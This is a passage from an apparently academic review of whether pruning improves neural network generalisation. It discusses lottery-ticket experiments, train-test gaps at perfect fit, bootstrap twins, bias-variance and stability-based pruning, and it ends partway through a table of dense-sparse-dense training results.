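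With 21% of its weights left, a reinitialised LeNet-300-100 took about 2.5 times as long as the winning ticket to reach early stopping, and was half a percentage point less accurate at that point. By the last iteration, every network with at least 5% of its weights left had 100% training accuracy, but the reinitialised ones still had lower test accuracy than the winning tickets. They had the same number of weights as the tickets, in the same places, so having fewer weights was not enough to produce the gain.

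The control does not rule out an effect of size. Under moderate pruning, restarted versions of Conv-2 and Conv-4 kept and even improved their accuracy at early stopping. Frankle and Carbin suggested that the tickets' connections alone may have helped. The smaller number of weights could also have helped, since the restarted networks differed from the dense ones in both respects.

It is less clear why the starting values matter. Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in LeNet-300-100's winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights did, which counts against the simple explanation that they started close to their final values. Starting from values of similar sizes was not enough, since drawing new values at random from the ticket's own set of starting weights worked little better than an ordinary restart. But the tickets did not need their exact starting values, because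 they still did better than restarted networks after the researchers added random noise with three times the spread of the original starting weights.

### Comparison with a well-trained dense network

The lottery ticket hypothesis has held up better than the gain in accuracy. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, the evidence strongly supports it. But the hypothesis concerns only matching the dense network, and some later definitions require slightly less. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), for example, defines a winning ticket as the sparsest candidate that matches the dense network within a chosen margin.

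Frankle and Carbin's appendices show that the size of the gain depends on how the dense network was trained. With a learning rate of 0.0002, pruning raised Conv-2's validation accuracy from 67.6% to 70.9%. With a rate of 0.0004, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 71.7%, but more than a third of that larger gain only made up for a worse dense network. The pruned network was 4.1 points more accurate than the better dense network. For LeNet-300-100 trained with momentum, a common variant of gradient descent, pruning never raised accuracy at the learning rate that gave the best dense network.

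They also tested two deeper networks, VGG-19 (20 million weights) and a 20-layer network (271,000 weights) that they called Resnet-18 and most later papers call ResNet-20. At the standard learning rate of 0.1, they found no winning tickets in either. At 0.01, ResNet-20's best tickets reached 89.5%, a point below the dense network trained at 0.1. Raising the learning rate gradually from zero to 0.03, a technique called warmup, brought the tickets up to 90.5%, the same as that dense network. For VGG-19, warmup improved the dense network by about a point, and tickets with as few as 1.5% of the original weights exceeded even that accuracy.

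*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun et al., 2018) repeated the restart control on CIFAR-10 at both learning rates. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs for networks with 80% of their weights removed in a single step.

| Network | Learning rate | Dense (%) | Pruned, original starting weights (%) | Pruned, new starting weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.69 | 92.75 | 92.07 |
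| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.76 | 93.74 | 93.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 91.06 | 90.92 | 89.71 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 93.48 | 91.83 | 91.69 |

The original starting weights helped only at the lower learning rate, where every network was less accurate than at the higher rate of 0.1. At 0.1, the pruned VGG-16 matched the dense network whichever starting weights it had, but the pruned ResNet-50 was more than 1.5 points less accurate than its dense original.

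One result in the same paper is more favourable to pruning. After half of VGG-19's convolutional weights were removed and the rest were given new starting values, the network reached 73.1% test accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.7% for the dense network after the same number of passes through the data. The original starting weights cannot explain this gain, but the smaller size or the choice of connections might. However, the same treatment reduced the accuracy of PreResNet-110, a much deeper network, from 77.0% to 75.5%.

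The length of training matters too. In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021), Ma, Yuan and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 160 passes through CIFAR-10, about twice as many as Frankle and Carbin had used. At a learning rate of 0.005, the longer training raised the dense network's accuracy from 88.0% to 89.6%, but a ticket with 91.4% of its weights removed improved only from 87.1% to 87.4%. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 as well brought the dense network to 92.3%. ResNet-20 has about a sixteenth as many weights as Conv-2, whose best accuracy after pruning was below 72%. The largest gains in Frankle and Carbin's paper therefore came from networks that were poor at the task to begin with.

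Ma and colleagues then set a stricter test. On CIFAR-10, a "jackpot" ticket had to come within half a point of the dense network trained at its best learning rate, and beat restarted networks by more than half a point. Although a ticket could pass without beating the dense network, none clearly passed. One from MobileNet-v1, with 83% of its weights removed, came close. Some pruned networks matched the dense one but failed because restarted networks did equally well. The test concentrated on sparsities of about 60% or more, so it does not rule out small gains from lighter pruning. On ImageNet and a reduced version of it, both larger than CIFAR-10, the researchers found no clear winning tickets even when they compared each ticket with a dense network trained at the same learning rate.

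### Resetting to a slightly later point

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis at Scale* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues found tickets at standard learning rates by resetting the surviving weights to their values from shortly after training began. For ResNet-20, they used the values from iteration 500 of 30,000. The resulting tickets beat the dense network, but the dense network was trained on the shorter schedule that Ma and colleagues later criticised. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 matched its dense original with 79% of its weights removed, and lost one point of accuracy with 89% removed. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports that magnitude pruning still needs to reset weights to their early-training values to find tickets in deeper models.

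Liu and colleagues suspected that the original starting values help at low learning rates because the weights do not move far from them. In *Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective* (2022), Sakamoto and Sato tested a related idea. As they raised the learning rate on clean labels, heavily pruned networks eventually lost accuracy, but the dense networks did not. They then added a penalty for moving the surviving weights of ResNet-20 away from their starting values, and found winning tickets even at a learning rate of 0.1. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not have this effect. The dense network's advantage at high learning rates may therefore come partly from a limitation of this way of finding tickets, and other pruning methods might do better.

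*Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) describes one such method and reports pruned networks about one percentage point more accurate than dense versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-20. But the dense ResNet-20 scored 90.55%, so the pruned one would have reached about 91.5%, below the 92.3% that Ma and colleagues obtained from a dense ResNet-20 with longer training.

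### Retests in 2026

In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a six-layer convolutional network and five sets of random starting weights. The dense network averaged 84.87% test accuracy, and the best pruned network, with 70% of its weights left, averaged 85.27%. The gain had disappeared by the time half the weights were left. With 10% left, the lottery tickets scored 83.72% and pruned networks restarted from different weights scored 80.92%, so the original starting weights still mattered at high sparsity.

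Johannsen suggests that pruning may mildly discourage overfitting (a regularising effect). Variation between runs would not readily explain the gain of 0.4 points. But in another experiment, Johannsen trained the same dense network with batches of 32 images and a lower learning rate. Its test accuracy was 85.52%, slightly higher than the best pruned network's, and its training accuracy was also 100%. Changing the training settings therefore improved test accuracy at least as much as pruning did.

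Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, pruned three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 over 20 rounds. Of the two convolutional networks, an ordinary ResNet18 gradually lost accuracy as they removed weights, while VGG11 matched its dense original up to about 90% sparsity. In both, restarted networks came close to the winning tickets. Pruning clearly raised accuracy only in a small vision transformer, and only in its Bayesian version, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. That version's accuracy rose until about half its weights were gone, and declined only above 90% sparsity. Kuhn and colleagues note that researchers usually first train vision transformers on much larger image collections, so this dense network may also have been a weak baseline.

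## What the gap shows when a network fits its training set perfectly

At 100% training accuracy, which Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets reached, the gap is just another name for the test error. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, see this as an obstacle to the usual way of studying generalisation, which divides test error into two parts:

$$
\text{test error}=\text{training error}+\underbrace{(\text{test error}-\text{training error})}_{\text{gap}}.
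$$

Theorists split test error into training error plus the gap between the two, and study each part separately. When a network fits its training set perfectly, the training error is zero, so the gap equals the test error and explaining the gap is the same problem as explaining the test error.

### Why a perfect fit looks like overfitting

A network that fits its training set perfectly often has a larger gap than a weaker network that doesn't, so it looks more overfitted. Its gap equals its entire test error, while the weaker network's gap is its test error minus its training error. The same thing can happen within one training run. Suppose a network correctly classifies 85% of training images and 83% of test images after ten passes through the data, and 100% and 93% after a hundred. Its gap has grown from 2 points to 7, but its test error has fallen from 17% to 7%.

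In classical statistics the gap does measure something useful, namely how much noise a model has memorised. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), a set of statistics notes, derives this for squared error. Keep the *n* training inputs *x*ᵢ but draw new labels for them, with new noise. The error on the new labels exceeds the error on the old ones by an average of

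$$
\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}\big(\varepsilon_i,\hat f(x_i)\big),
$$

where *ε*ᵢ is the noise in the original label and *f̂*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's prediction. The more closely the predictions follow the noise, the wider the gap. For ordinary linear regression with *p* weights and noise variance σ², the expression equals 2σ²*p*/*n*. Each weight removed therefore narrows the average gap by 2σ²/*n*, whether or not the weight was useful.

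This relation ends at *p* = *n*. From there on the model reproduces every training label, including the noise, and the gap is 2σ² however many weights the model has. As the notes point out, the result cannot distinguish between models that fit perfectly, although some predict much better than others on new inputs. If the labels contain no noise, σ² is zero and so is this version of the gap. When a network fits clean labels perfectly, the ordinary gap therefore comes entirely from its mistakes on new inputs.

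Inspecting the trained model also does not settle whether its perfect fit is harmful. In *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, Bartlett and Long (2020) studied linear regression that selects the smallest weights among all perfect fits. They considered formulas that use the trained model and the number of examples to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the model's error beyond the noise. Under a mild condition on the formula, they proved that for some ordinary-looking data sources, the true error beyond the noise shrinks towards zero as the data grow, while the guaranteed limit often stays above a fixed constant.

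Their proof compares two kinds of data source that produce indistinguishable trained models. In the first, the training inputs reappear at test time, so memorised noise causes errors. In the second, they never reappear, and the memorised noise can be almost harmless. A guarantee that is valid for both must allow for far more error than occurs in the second. A guarantee based on counting a pruned model's remaining weights would have the same problem, at least in linear regression.

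### A twin trained on fresh examples

Nakkiran and colleagues propose comparing the network with a twin instead of with its own training accuracy. The twin has the same design, learning-rate schedule and number of training steps, but every step uses new examples. If *f*ₜ is the ordinary network after *t* steps and *f*ₜ^fresh is its twin, then

$$
\operatorname{TestError}(f_t)=\operatorname{TestError}(f_t^{\text{fresh}})+\underbrace{\big[\operatorname{TestError}(f_t)-\operatorname{TestError}(f_t^{\text{fresh}})\big]}_{\text{bootstrap error}}.
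$$

The bootstrap error is the increase in error caused by reusing examples. It is much closer to overfitting in the strict sense than the gap between training and test accuracy is, because it compares two results on new data.

A network that makes 100 passes through 50,000 images needs a twin trained on 5 million different ones, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore generated 6 million similar images with a model trained on CIFAR-10, and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. The ordinary networks made 100 passes through 50,000 of these images, and the twins made one pass through 5 million.

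Another test used 155,000 real photographs of birds and hunting dogs from ImageNet. The ordinary networks made 120 passes through 10,000 of them. The twins made just under eight passes through the full set, with random crops and flips so that a repeated picture was never quite the same.

The main measure was soft-error. An image classifier gives each class a probability, and its soft-error is one minus the probability of the correct class, averaged over the test images. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 70% for an image of a cat, the soft-error for that image is 0.3, although ordinary test error would count the answer as right.

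Nakkiran and colleagues chose soft-error partly because of ambiguous images. Suppose that 90% of images of a certain kind are labelled "cat" and 10% are labelled "dog". With unlimited data, the twin learns to answer "cat" every time and is wrong in 10% of cases. A network that has memorised a sample of these labels tends to give the two answers in the same proportions as the labels, so it is wrong in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of cases. Both networks have a soft-error of 18% if the twin assigns probabilities of 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog". Soft-error therefore hides some of the harm that memorising noisy labels can do, and pruning is supposed to prevent such harm. The researchers also compared ordinary test errors and found that the differences were often reasonably small, but less consistently so.

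Both networks stopped training when the ordinary one reached 1% training error or completed its planned passes. Without this rule, the twin would keep improving on new data after the ordinary network had almost stopped changing.

At the end of training, the ordinary network and its twin usually had similar soft-errors on test images. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the difference was often within 3 percentage points across 500 randomly chosen convolutional designs with 70,000 to 5.5 million weights. In a separate comparison of a ResNet18, a fully connected network and a vision transformer, the ordinary networks stayed close to their twins despite large gaps between training and test performance. A twin that makes one pass has almost no such gap, because each training example is as new to it as a test image. Networks with very different gaps can therefore perform about equally well on new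 data.

One of their experiments bears directly on the size-reduction hypothesis. They compared a convolutional network of 6.6 million weights with a fully connected version of 1.17 billion weights, which can represent every function that the smaller one can. Both fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the smaller network was much more accurate on test images. The larger network did worse because it learned more slowly, not because it had memorised its training set, since the same network trained without reusing any image had nearly the same test error. The same could be true of some dense networks that do worse than their pruned versions, as Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets also learned faster. However, the experiment did not test pruning, because the convolutional network shares its weights across positions as well as having fewer of them.

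The results don't rule out some overfitting. A difference of 3 points is small compared with many gaps, but pruning a well-trained network on CIFAR-10 typically changes its accuracy by about a point or less, so overfitting that lowered accuracy by one point could easily go unnoticed in this comparison. The bootstrap error was also larger with small training sets and without random crops and flips. In a linear regression with 1,000 input variables and 20 training examples, the twin did much better than the ordinary model. *Generalizing similarity in noisy setups* (2022) repeated the comparison with networks that judge pairs of inputs and found that noisy labels also widen the difference. The comparison stops once the fit is nearly perfect, and pruning experiments often continue training well past that point.

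### Variance and network width

The classical argument for pruning predicts that a network with fewer weights will have lower variance. For linear regression with fewer weights than examples, Neal and colleagues give the variance at the training inputs as σ²*p*/*n*, which is half the gap calculated above. The variance and the gap both stop growing once the model has at least as many weights as examples. Experiments are needed to test whether the two are linked in the same way in neural networks.

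Neal and colleagues measured variance in fully connected networks with one hidden layer. For each width, they trained 50 networks on 50 versions of the training set, each drawn at random from the original with replacement, and compared their predictions. They generally kept training long after the networks reached 100% training accuracy, and used no dropout or other regularisation. On handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, both bias and variance fell as the networks became wider. Bias, variance and test error also fell with width on a training set of only 100 digits, although the researchers had to tune the learning rate for each width.

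Among networks that fit their training set perfectly, the narrower ones had both a wider gap between training and test accuracy and higher total variance. The size-reduction hypothesis predicts the reverse. Neal and colleagues also re-examined the 1992 experiments by Geman and colleagues and found that the results did not support the claim that variance rises with the number of hidden units. Geman and colleagues had attributed this discrepancy to incomplete training.

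In symbols, with *S* for the training sample and *O* for the randomness of training, Neal and colleagues' split of the total variance is

$$
\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[\operatorname{Var}_O(\hat f(x)\mid S)\big]}_{\text{due to training}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}_O[\hat f(x)\mid S]\big)}_{\text{due to the sample}}.
$$

They estimated the two terms from 100 networks per width, using ten random seeds for each level of averaging. In networks large enough to fit the data, the part due to training shrank with width, while the part due to the sample rose slowly and then levelled off. Overall error was falling, so the gap at a perfect fit could narrow without the networks becoming less sensitive to the sample, and that sensitivity is the kind of variance the classical argument concerns.

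Researchers disagree about whether the training sample or the random seed accounts for more of the variance. Neal and colleagues found that the sample accounted for most of it in their wide networks, while *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the seed did. The seed still accounted for most of the variance when the resampled training sets left out some examples, which increased the effect of the data.

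Yang and colleagues used a deeper network, ResNet34, and avoided overlapping training sets. They split CIFAR-10's training images into two random halves of 25,000, trained a network on each, and repeated this with three different splits. They estimated the variance at each test image as half the squared difference between the two networks' predictions. As they increased the width from an eighth of the standard value to four times it, bias kept falling, while variance rose and then fell. The pattern also appeared with other network designs, image datasets and loss functions. To check the estimates, they repeated the measurement on two separate parts of the data, and the variances differed by only 3% on average.

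In their main experiment, bias was much larger than variance, so total error fell steadily with width. Among the narrower networks, performance on new images improved even as variance rose. The size of the bias also undermines the usual reading of the gap as evidence of overfitting. When a network fits its training set perfectly, its training error is zero, so its gap in squared error equals its whole test error, including bias. A wide gap can therefore consist mostly of bias, which is the opposite of the problem pruning is meant to solve.

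When Yang and colleagues compared ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers, the deeper networks generally had lower bias and slightly higher variance, by around 0.01, and their total error was typically lower. Using fewer layers would have reduced variance but usually made the networks less accurate.

Variance can be substantial when the gap is almost zero. Yang and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network with a random, fixed first layer and far more training examples than weights. Let γ be the number of hidden units divided by the number of input variables. With very weak regularisation and γ below 1, the squared bias is (1 − γ)² and the variance is γ(1 − γ), so the total error is 1 − γ. The variance is 0.1875 at both γ = 0.25 and γ = 0.75, but the total error falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Training and test error are nearly equal in both cases because there is so much data. The gap does not reflect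 the variance, which comes from the random first layer rather than the training sample.

### Disagreement between networks

A simpler measure of how much predictions change is the disagreement rate, the share of test images that two networks of the same design classify differently after each is trained to a perfect fit on a separate sample. If each network has a test error of *ε*, this rate could lie anywhere between 0 and 2*ε*. Nakkiran and Bansal found in 2020 that it nearly equals *ε*. The gap between training and test accuracy at a perfect fit is also *ε*, so this result is the best evidence that a wide gap there goes with unstable predictions.

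Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, showed that the rate at which two networks disagree can approximate their test error even when both train on the same data. They trained pairs of ResNet18 networks, varying settings such as width, depth and batch size. Test error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate when the two networks had different training data, and 1 to 1.3 times when they had the same data but different starting weights or a different order of examples. Most of the disagreement therefore appears even when the sample stays the same, so it is not good evidence that the networks had fitted peculiarities of one sample.

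Jiang and colleagues explain the near-equality by calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Suppose that 70% of the trained networks call a certain kind of image a cat and 30% call it a dog. If the networks are calibrated as a group, 70% of these images are cats. A randomly chosen network is then wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), and two randomly chosen networks disagree equally often. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) found that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement increases, and that checking it on new data requires labels.

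The equality does not always hold. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) points out that two runs of a training procedure with no randomness produce identical networks, which never disagree, however inaccurate they are. Researchers would have to check whether the equality holds for pruned networks. Even if it does, any reduction in test error would lower disagreement, so lower disagreement could not show that removing weights caused the improvement.

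No one appears to have measured how the predictions of pruned networks vary across training samples. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) comes close. It counts the test images that two copies of a pruned network classify differently, but the copies were trained on the same examples in different orders. *TPV* (2025) analyses how a trained network's predictions vary when its weights change, including through pruning, rather than when its training sample changes.

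Lower variance is a popular explanation for gains after pruning. *Post-Training Probability Manifold Correction via Structured SVD Pruning and Self-Referential Distillation* (2026) proposes that a compressed network improves when its variance falls by more than its squared bias rises. This is correct for squared error, but the evidence offered that this condition was met is the improvement itself. By the same reasoning, distillation (training a network to imitate another's outputs) should not have helped a dense network. But the researchers concluded that distillation worked with or without pruning, which suggests that it could also explain the compressed networks' gains.

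### When a perfect fit does harm

Some networks get worse on held-out data as they approach a perfect fit. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) call overfitting benign if performance on held-out data does not drop while the network fits more of its training examples. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, and it reached a perfect fit with no such drop. They also trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet for 500 passes instead of the usual 90. Its test loss rose as it fitted the training set more closely, and the network performed best in the middle of training.

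Like squared error, test loss can rise without the network making more mistakes. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. If that probability falls from 1% to 0.01% on an image the network already misclassifies, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the number of mistakes stays the same. In the fresh-data experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the test loss of an ordinary ResNet18 moved far from its twin's, while their soft-errors remained close. They attributed this to long training, which makes a network's probabilities more extreme.

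However, Wen and colleagues also recorded accuracy in another ImageNet experiment, with a ResNet101. When they continued training on all the images, accuracy on held-out images fell. In a second run, from the 89th pass onwards, they dropped training images whose label was not among the network's five most probable classes, and held-out accuracy continued to rise.

Wen and colleagues blame the combination of errors in ImageNet's labels, including images that could reasonably have several labels, and too few weights per image. Their ResNets have about 10 million weights for ImageNet's roughly one million training images, or about ten weights per image, compared with about 200 per image on CIFAR-10. They proved that when a linear classifier with a fixed ratio of weights to examples perfectly fits partly wrong labels, it is left with an error that does not vanish as the data grow. Stopping training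 early or having clean labels avoids this.

The experiment with dropped images supports their explanation but does not isolate the effect of wrong labels, because the rule would also remove unusual images that are correctly labelled. If the explanation is right, the effect of pruning is uncertain. Removing 90% of a ResNet's weights would leave about as many weights as ImageNet has images. This would move the network further from the conditions in which a perfect fit is harmless, but it might also prevent the network from reaching a perfect fit.

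A perfect fit can be harmful even when the labels are clean. In the double descent experiments on CIFAR-100, test error peaked near the interpolation threshold even without added label noise, and pruning can push a network towards that threshold. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* notes that earlier theories predicted a sharp change from harmless to harmful overfitting once noise became large enough relative to the useful features, but that large networks rarely show this harm in practice. It adds that when many examples are unusual, a network may need to memorise them to reach the best accuracy.

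### Comparisons that would show overfitting

The simplest way to detect overfitting is to plot test accuracy throughout training. If a dense network's test accuracy falls while its training accuracy is still rising, the closer fit is making it generalise worse. A pruned network that avoids this fall and finishes with higher test accuracy has overfitted less in the strict sense. Researchers should plot accuracy as well as loss, and use separate validation images to choose when to stop training.

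A network can overfit even if its test accuracy never falls. It can learn harmful peculiarities of the training set along with useful features, so its test accuracy keeps rising, but by less than if it had trained on new examples. Comparing both the dense and the pruned network with twins trained on fresh data could detect this. The table gives invented test errors for two pruned networks that improve on the dense one by the same amount.

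| Network | Test error with reused examples (%) | Test error with fresh examples (%) | Cost of reuse (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Pruned D | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Pruned E | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Pruned network D overfits less than the dense network because reusing training examples harms it less. Reuse harms pruned network E as much as it harms the dense network, and E does better only because it learns better from any data. If both pruned networks fit the training set perfectly, their gaps between training and test accuracy are identical.

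Such an experiment would need a lot of data. Eight rounds of pruning involve nine trainings, so if each consisted of 100 passes through 50,000 images, the twin would need 45 million images. The researcher would also have to use fresh examples to choose which of the twin's weights to remove, since the choice could otherwise carry over peculiarities of the reused sample.

To test whether pruning lowers variance, researchers would have to repeat the training and pruning on different training samples, choosing again each time which weights to remove. With the design that Neal and colleagues used, which had 100 networks per width, reaching a single sparsity after eight rounds of pruning would require 900 trainings. Repetition on a larger scale is already practical for models that take less compute to train. According to *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026),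 Riley and Collins retrained on 1,000 resampled sets of patients to assess how stable clinical risk predictions were. For pruning, researchers would also need to measure bias.

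## Removing the same number of weights in different ways

If pruned networks generalise better because they have fewer weights, removing the same number of weights from the same layers should help equally, however it is done. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019) tested this prediction in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*. They fixed the total number of weights to remove, but varied which ones they removed and how many at a time. Up to a point, the networks that lost more accuracy at the moment of pruning ended up more accurate.

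### Gentle and abrupt pruning

Bartoldson and colleagues measured test accuracy immediately before and after each pruning step. If these accuracies are *t*_pre and *t*_post, the instability of the step is

$$
\text{instability}=\frac{t_{\text{pre}}-t_{\text{post}}}{t_{\text{pre}}},
$$

and its stability is one minus the instability. Suppose a network classifies 80% of test images correctly before a step and 76% after it. The instability is (80 − 76)/80, or 5%, and the stability is 95%. Training then continues, and the network has a chance to recover.

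They trained two image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 for 325 passes through the data. During training they removed whole filters from the last four convolutional layers, which cut VGG11's weights by 42% and ResNet18's by 46%. In the main comparison they removed either the smallest filters gradually, the smallest filters in larger groups, or the largest filters in larger groups. They ran each setting ten times. Every network reached 100% training accuracy, so its gap equalled its test error.

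The correlation between stability and final test accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The table gives the averages for ResNet18, including those from a follow-up experiment. In the follow-up, the researchers removed 59% of the weights and did three runs per setting.

| Filters removed | Stability, 46% removed (%) | Test accuracy, 46% removed (%) | Stability, 59% removed (%) | Test accuracy, 59% removed (%) |
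|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, gradually | 99.96 | 87.65 | 99.94 | 87.52 |
| Smallest, abruptly | 99.47 | 87.72 | 98.91 | 87.95 |
| Largest, abruptly | 98.90 | 88.03 | 98.14 | 87.48 |

With 46% of the weights removed, the most disruptive setting beat the gentlest by 0.38 points. The size-reduction hypothesis cannot explain this difference, because the networks had lost the same number of weights from each layer. With 59% removed, however, the most disruptive setting did worst. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied the size of the pruning steps in VGG11. When they pruned small or random filters, larger steps helped until all the pruning happened in a single step. When they pruned the largest filters, which was already disruptive, larger steps lowered accuracy.

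The correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem. Each comes from 30 runs across only three settings, which also differ in which filters remain and how long the network trains between steps. Either difference could affect accuracy. Ranking the filters in a way that gave a wider range of stability strengthened the correlations to −0.88 and −0.65, but the researchers report that some correlations weakened after a computer received a new graphics driver, for reasons they had not identified.

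In a poster of the same title, Bartoldson, Barbu and colleagues (2020) ranked the weights in the largest layer of Conv4, a small convolutional network, by magnitude and removed a tenth of them. The final gap between training and test accuracy depended on which tenth they removed. This is further evidence that the number of weights removed does not determine the gap.

### The trade-off under standard training

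The main experiment used neither weight decay, which keeps weights small, nor data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. Both are common ways to reduce overfitting. A NeurIPS reviewer of *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2020) objected that the networks scored only 85% to 87% on CIFAR-10. The much smaller ResNet-20 typically reaches about 91%. Another reviewer asked for the gap between training and test accuracy, because higher test accuracy alone might reflect better optimisation.

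Bartoldson and colleagues also trained ResNet18, ResNet20 and ResNet56 with weight decay and data augmentation. They removed 10% of the filters from every layer they pruned, in two or three steps. Some of these networks did not fit their training sets perfectly, so they plotted the gap as well as test accuracy. Among the pruned networks, lower stability went with both higher test accuracy and a smaller gap. A worse fit to the training data would not by itself produce this combination.

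But on average the pruned networks did not beat the dense ones. The trade-off therefore helped predict which pruned network would do better, but it did not show that pruning was worthwhile. The researchers then pruned ResNet18 more gently. The dense network averaged 94.35% test accuracy, compared with 94.41% after they removed 10% of each layer and 94.25% after they removed 6%. Removing 10% therefore led to only six more correctly classified images out of 10,000 than the dense network. The two pruned networks had also lost different numbers of weights, so the difference between them can't be attributed to instability alone.

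Bartoldson and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 for 4,000 passes and removed 15% of its weights, all from the last convolutional layer. As a control, they also trained a network built at the reduced size from the start. The dense network scored 73.28% and the control scored 73.11%, so smaller size alone did not help. Removing the smallest filters during training gave 73.22%, and removing the largest gave 73.41%. Removing the largest filters was significantly better than the other two ways of reaching the same size, but its lead of 0.13 points over the dense network could easily be chance with three runs each. Pruning more of the network quickly made it worse than the dense one.

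### Returning the removed weights

If pruning reduces overfitting because it leaves fewer weights, then putting the weights back should undo the benefit. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with VGG11, using the setting that removes the largest filters. They held those filters at zero for 1, 50 or 1,105 training batches and then resumed training them, rather than removing them permanently. A full pass through the data was 391 batches.

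Holding the filters at zero for 50 batches gave almost the same final test accuracy as removing them permanently. On the published schedule, the network was missing filters for less than 1% of its training and finished with all its weights. The returned filters contributed to its accuracy, since removing them at the end caused a marked drop. In a variant, restoring the filters to the values they had before they were zeroed gave a similar benefit.

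The researchers also added random noise to the same filters, matching its spread to that of an untouched filter's weights. Test accuracy rose substantially when they kept adding noise for 1,105 batches.

This is strong evidence against the size-reduction hypothesis for these networks, because the gain did not require a permanent reduction in size. It is weaker evidence that pruning works by adding noise, because two treatments can raise accuracy by the same amount for different reasons. One of the NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that almost any method of reducing overfitting would be expected to help such large networks with no other regularisation.

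### From noise to flat solutions

Bartoldson and colleagues propose that pruning acts as noise during training. DropConnect, a relative of dropout, multiplies each weight by a random number that is either zero or one. Pruning can be seen as the extreme case in which the number is always zero for the chosen weights. Suddenly removing important filters corrupts the features that later layers depend on, so the remaining weights have to adapt. According to this account, they settle on a solution less sensitive to small disturbances.

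Researchers call such a solution flat. A small change in the weights raises the loss only a little at a flat solution, but much more at a sharp one. As in Optimal Brain Damage, moving a weight with curvature *h* a distance *ε* from the minimum raises the loss by about ½*hε*². With a curvature of 100, a move of about 0.045 raises the loss by 0.1. With a curvature of 1, the weight can move ten times as far for the same rise in loss.

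The researchers measured flatness in VGG11 in several ways, including the curvature of the loss, how much its slope varies with the choice of images, and how far the weights can move before the loss rises by 0.1. Less stable pruning led to flatter solutions on all these measures, and flatter solutions had higher test accuracy.

These results fit the proposed explanation but do not prove it. The researchers did not vary flatness on its own, so pruning could have raised accuracy and flatness separately. They also measured flatness on test images. Images that the network classifies correctly and confidently barely affect the slope of the loss, so the slope measure depends mostly on mistakes and uncertain cases. A network that made fewer test mistakes would tend to look flatter on that measure, whatever made it improve.

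Researchers still disagree about whether flatter solutions generalise better. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the curvature of the loss surface without changing any prediction. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites this problem, along with evidence that sharp solutions can generalise well and that flatness sometimes goes with worse generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) cites flatness measures that avoid the scaling problem and are still linked to generalisation. Heavily pruned networks pose a further difficulty, since *SAFE* (2025) cites work that links high sparsity to sharper loss surfaces.

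### Dense-sparse-dense training

Han, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *DSD*, had already found that networks could improve after their pruned weights were restored. In dense-sparse-dense training, they first train the dense network, then remove the smallest 25% to 50% of the weights in most layers and retrain. Finally, they restore the missing weights at zero and train the whole network again at a lower learning rate. The aim is a better dense network, so the final network is no smaller than the original.

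They compared the results with dense networks that they trained for longer. The table gives top-1 error on ImageNet for the first four networks and on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-20.

| Network | Original dense network (%) | After the sparse phase (%) | After restoring the weights (%) | Dense network with extra training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 31.14 | 30.58 | 30.02 | 30.20 |
| VGG-16 | 31.50 | 28.19 | 27.19 | 29.33 |
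| ResNet-18 | 30.43 | 30.15 | 29.17 | 30.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.01 | 23.55 | 22.89 | 23.58 |
| ResNet-20 | 8.26 | 8.12 | 7.89 | 7.97 |

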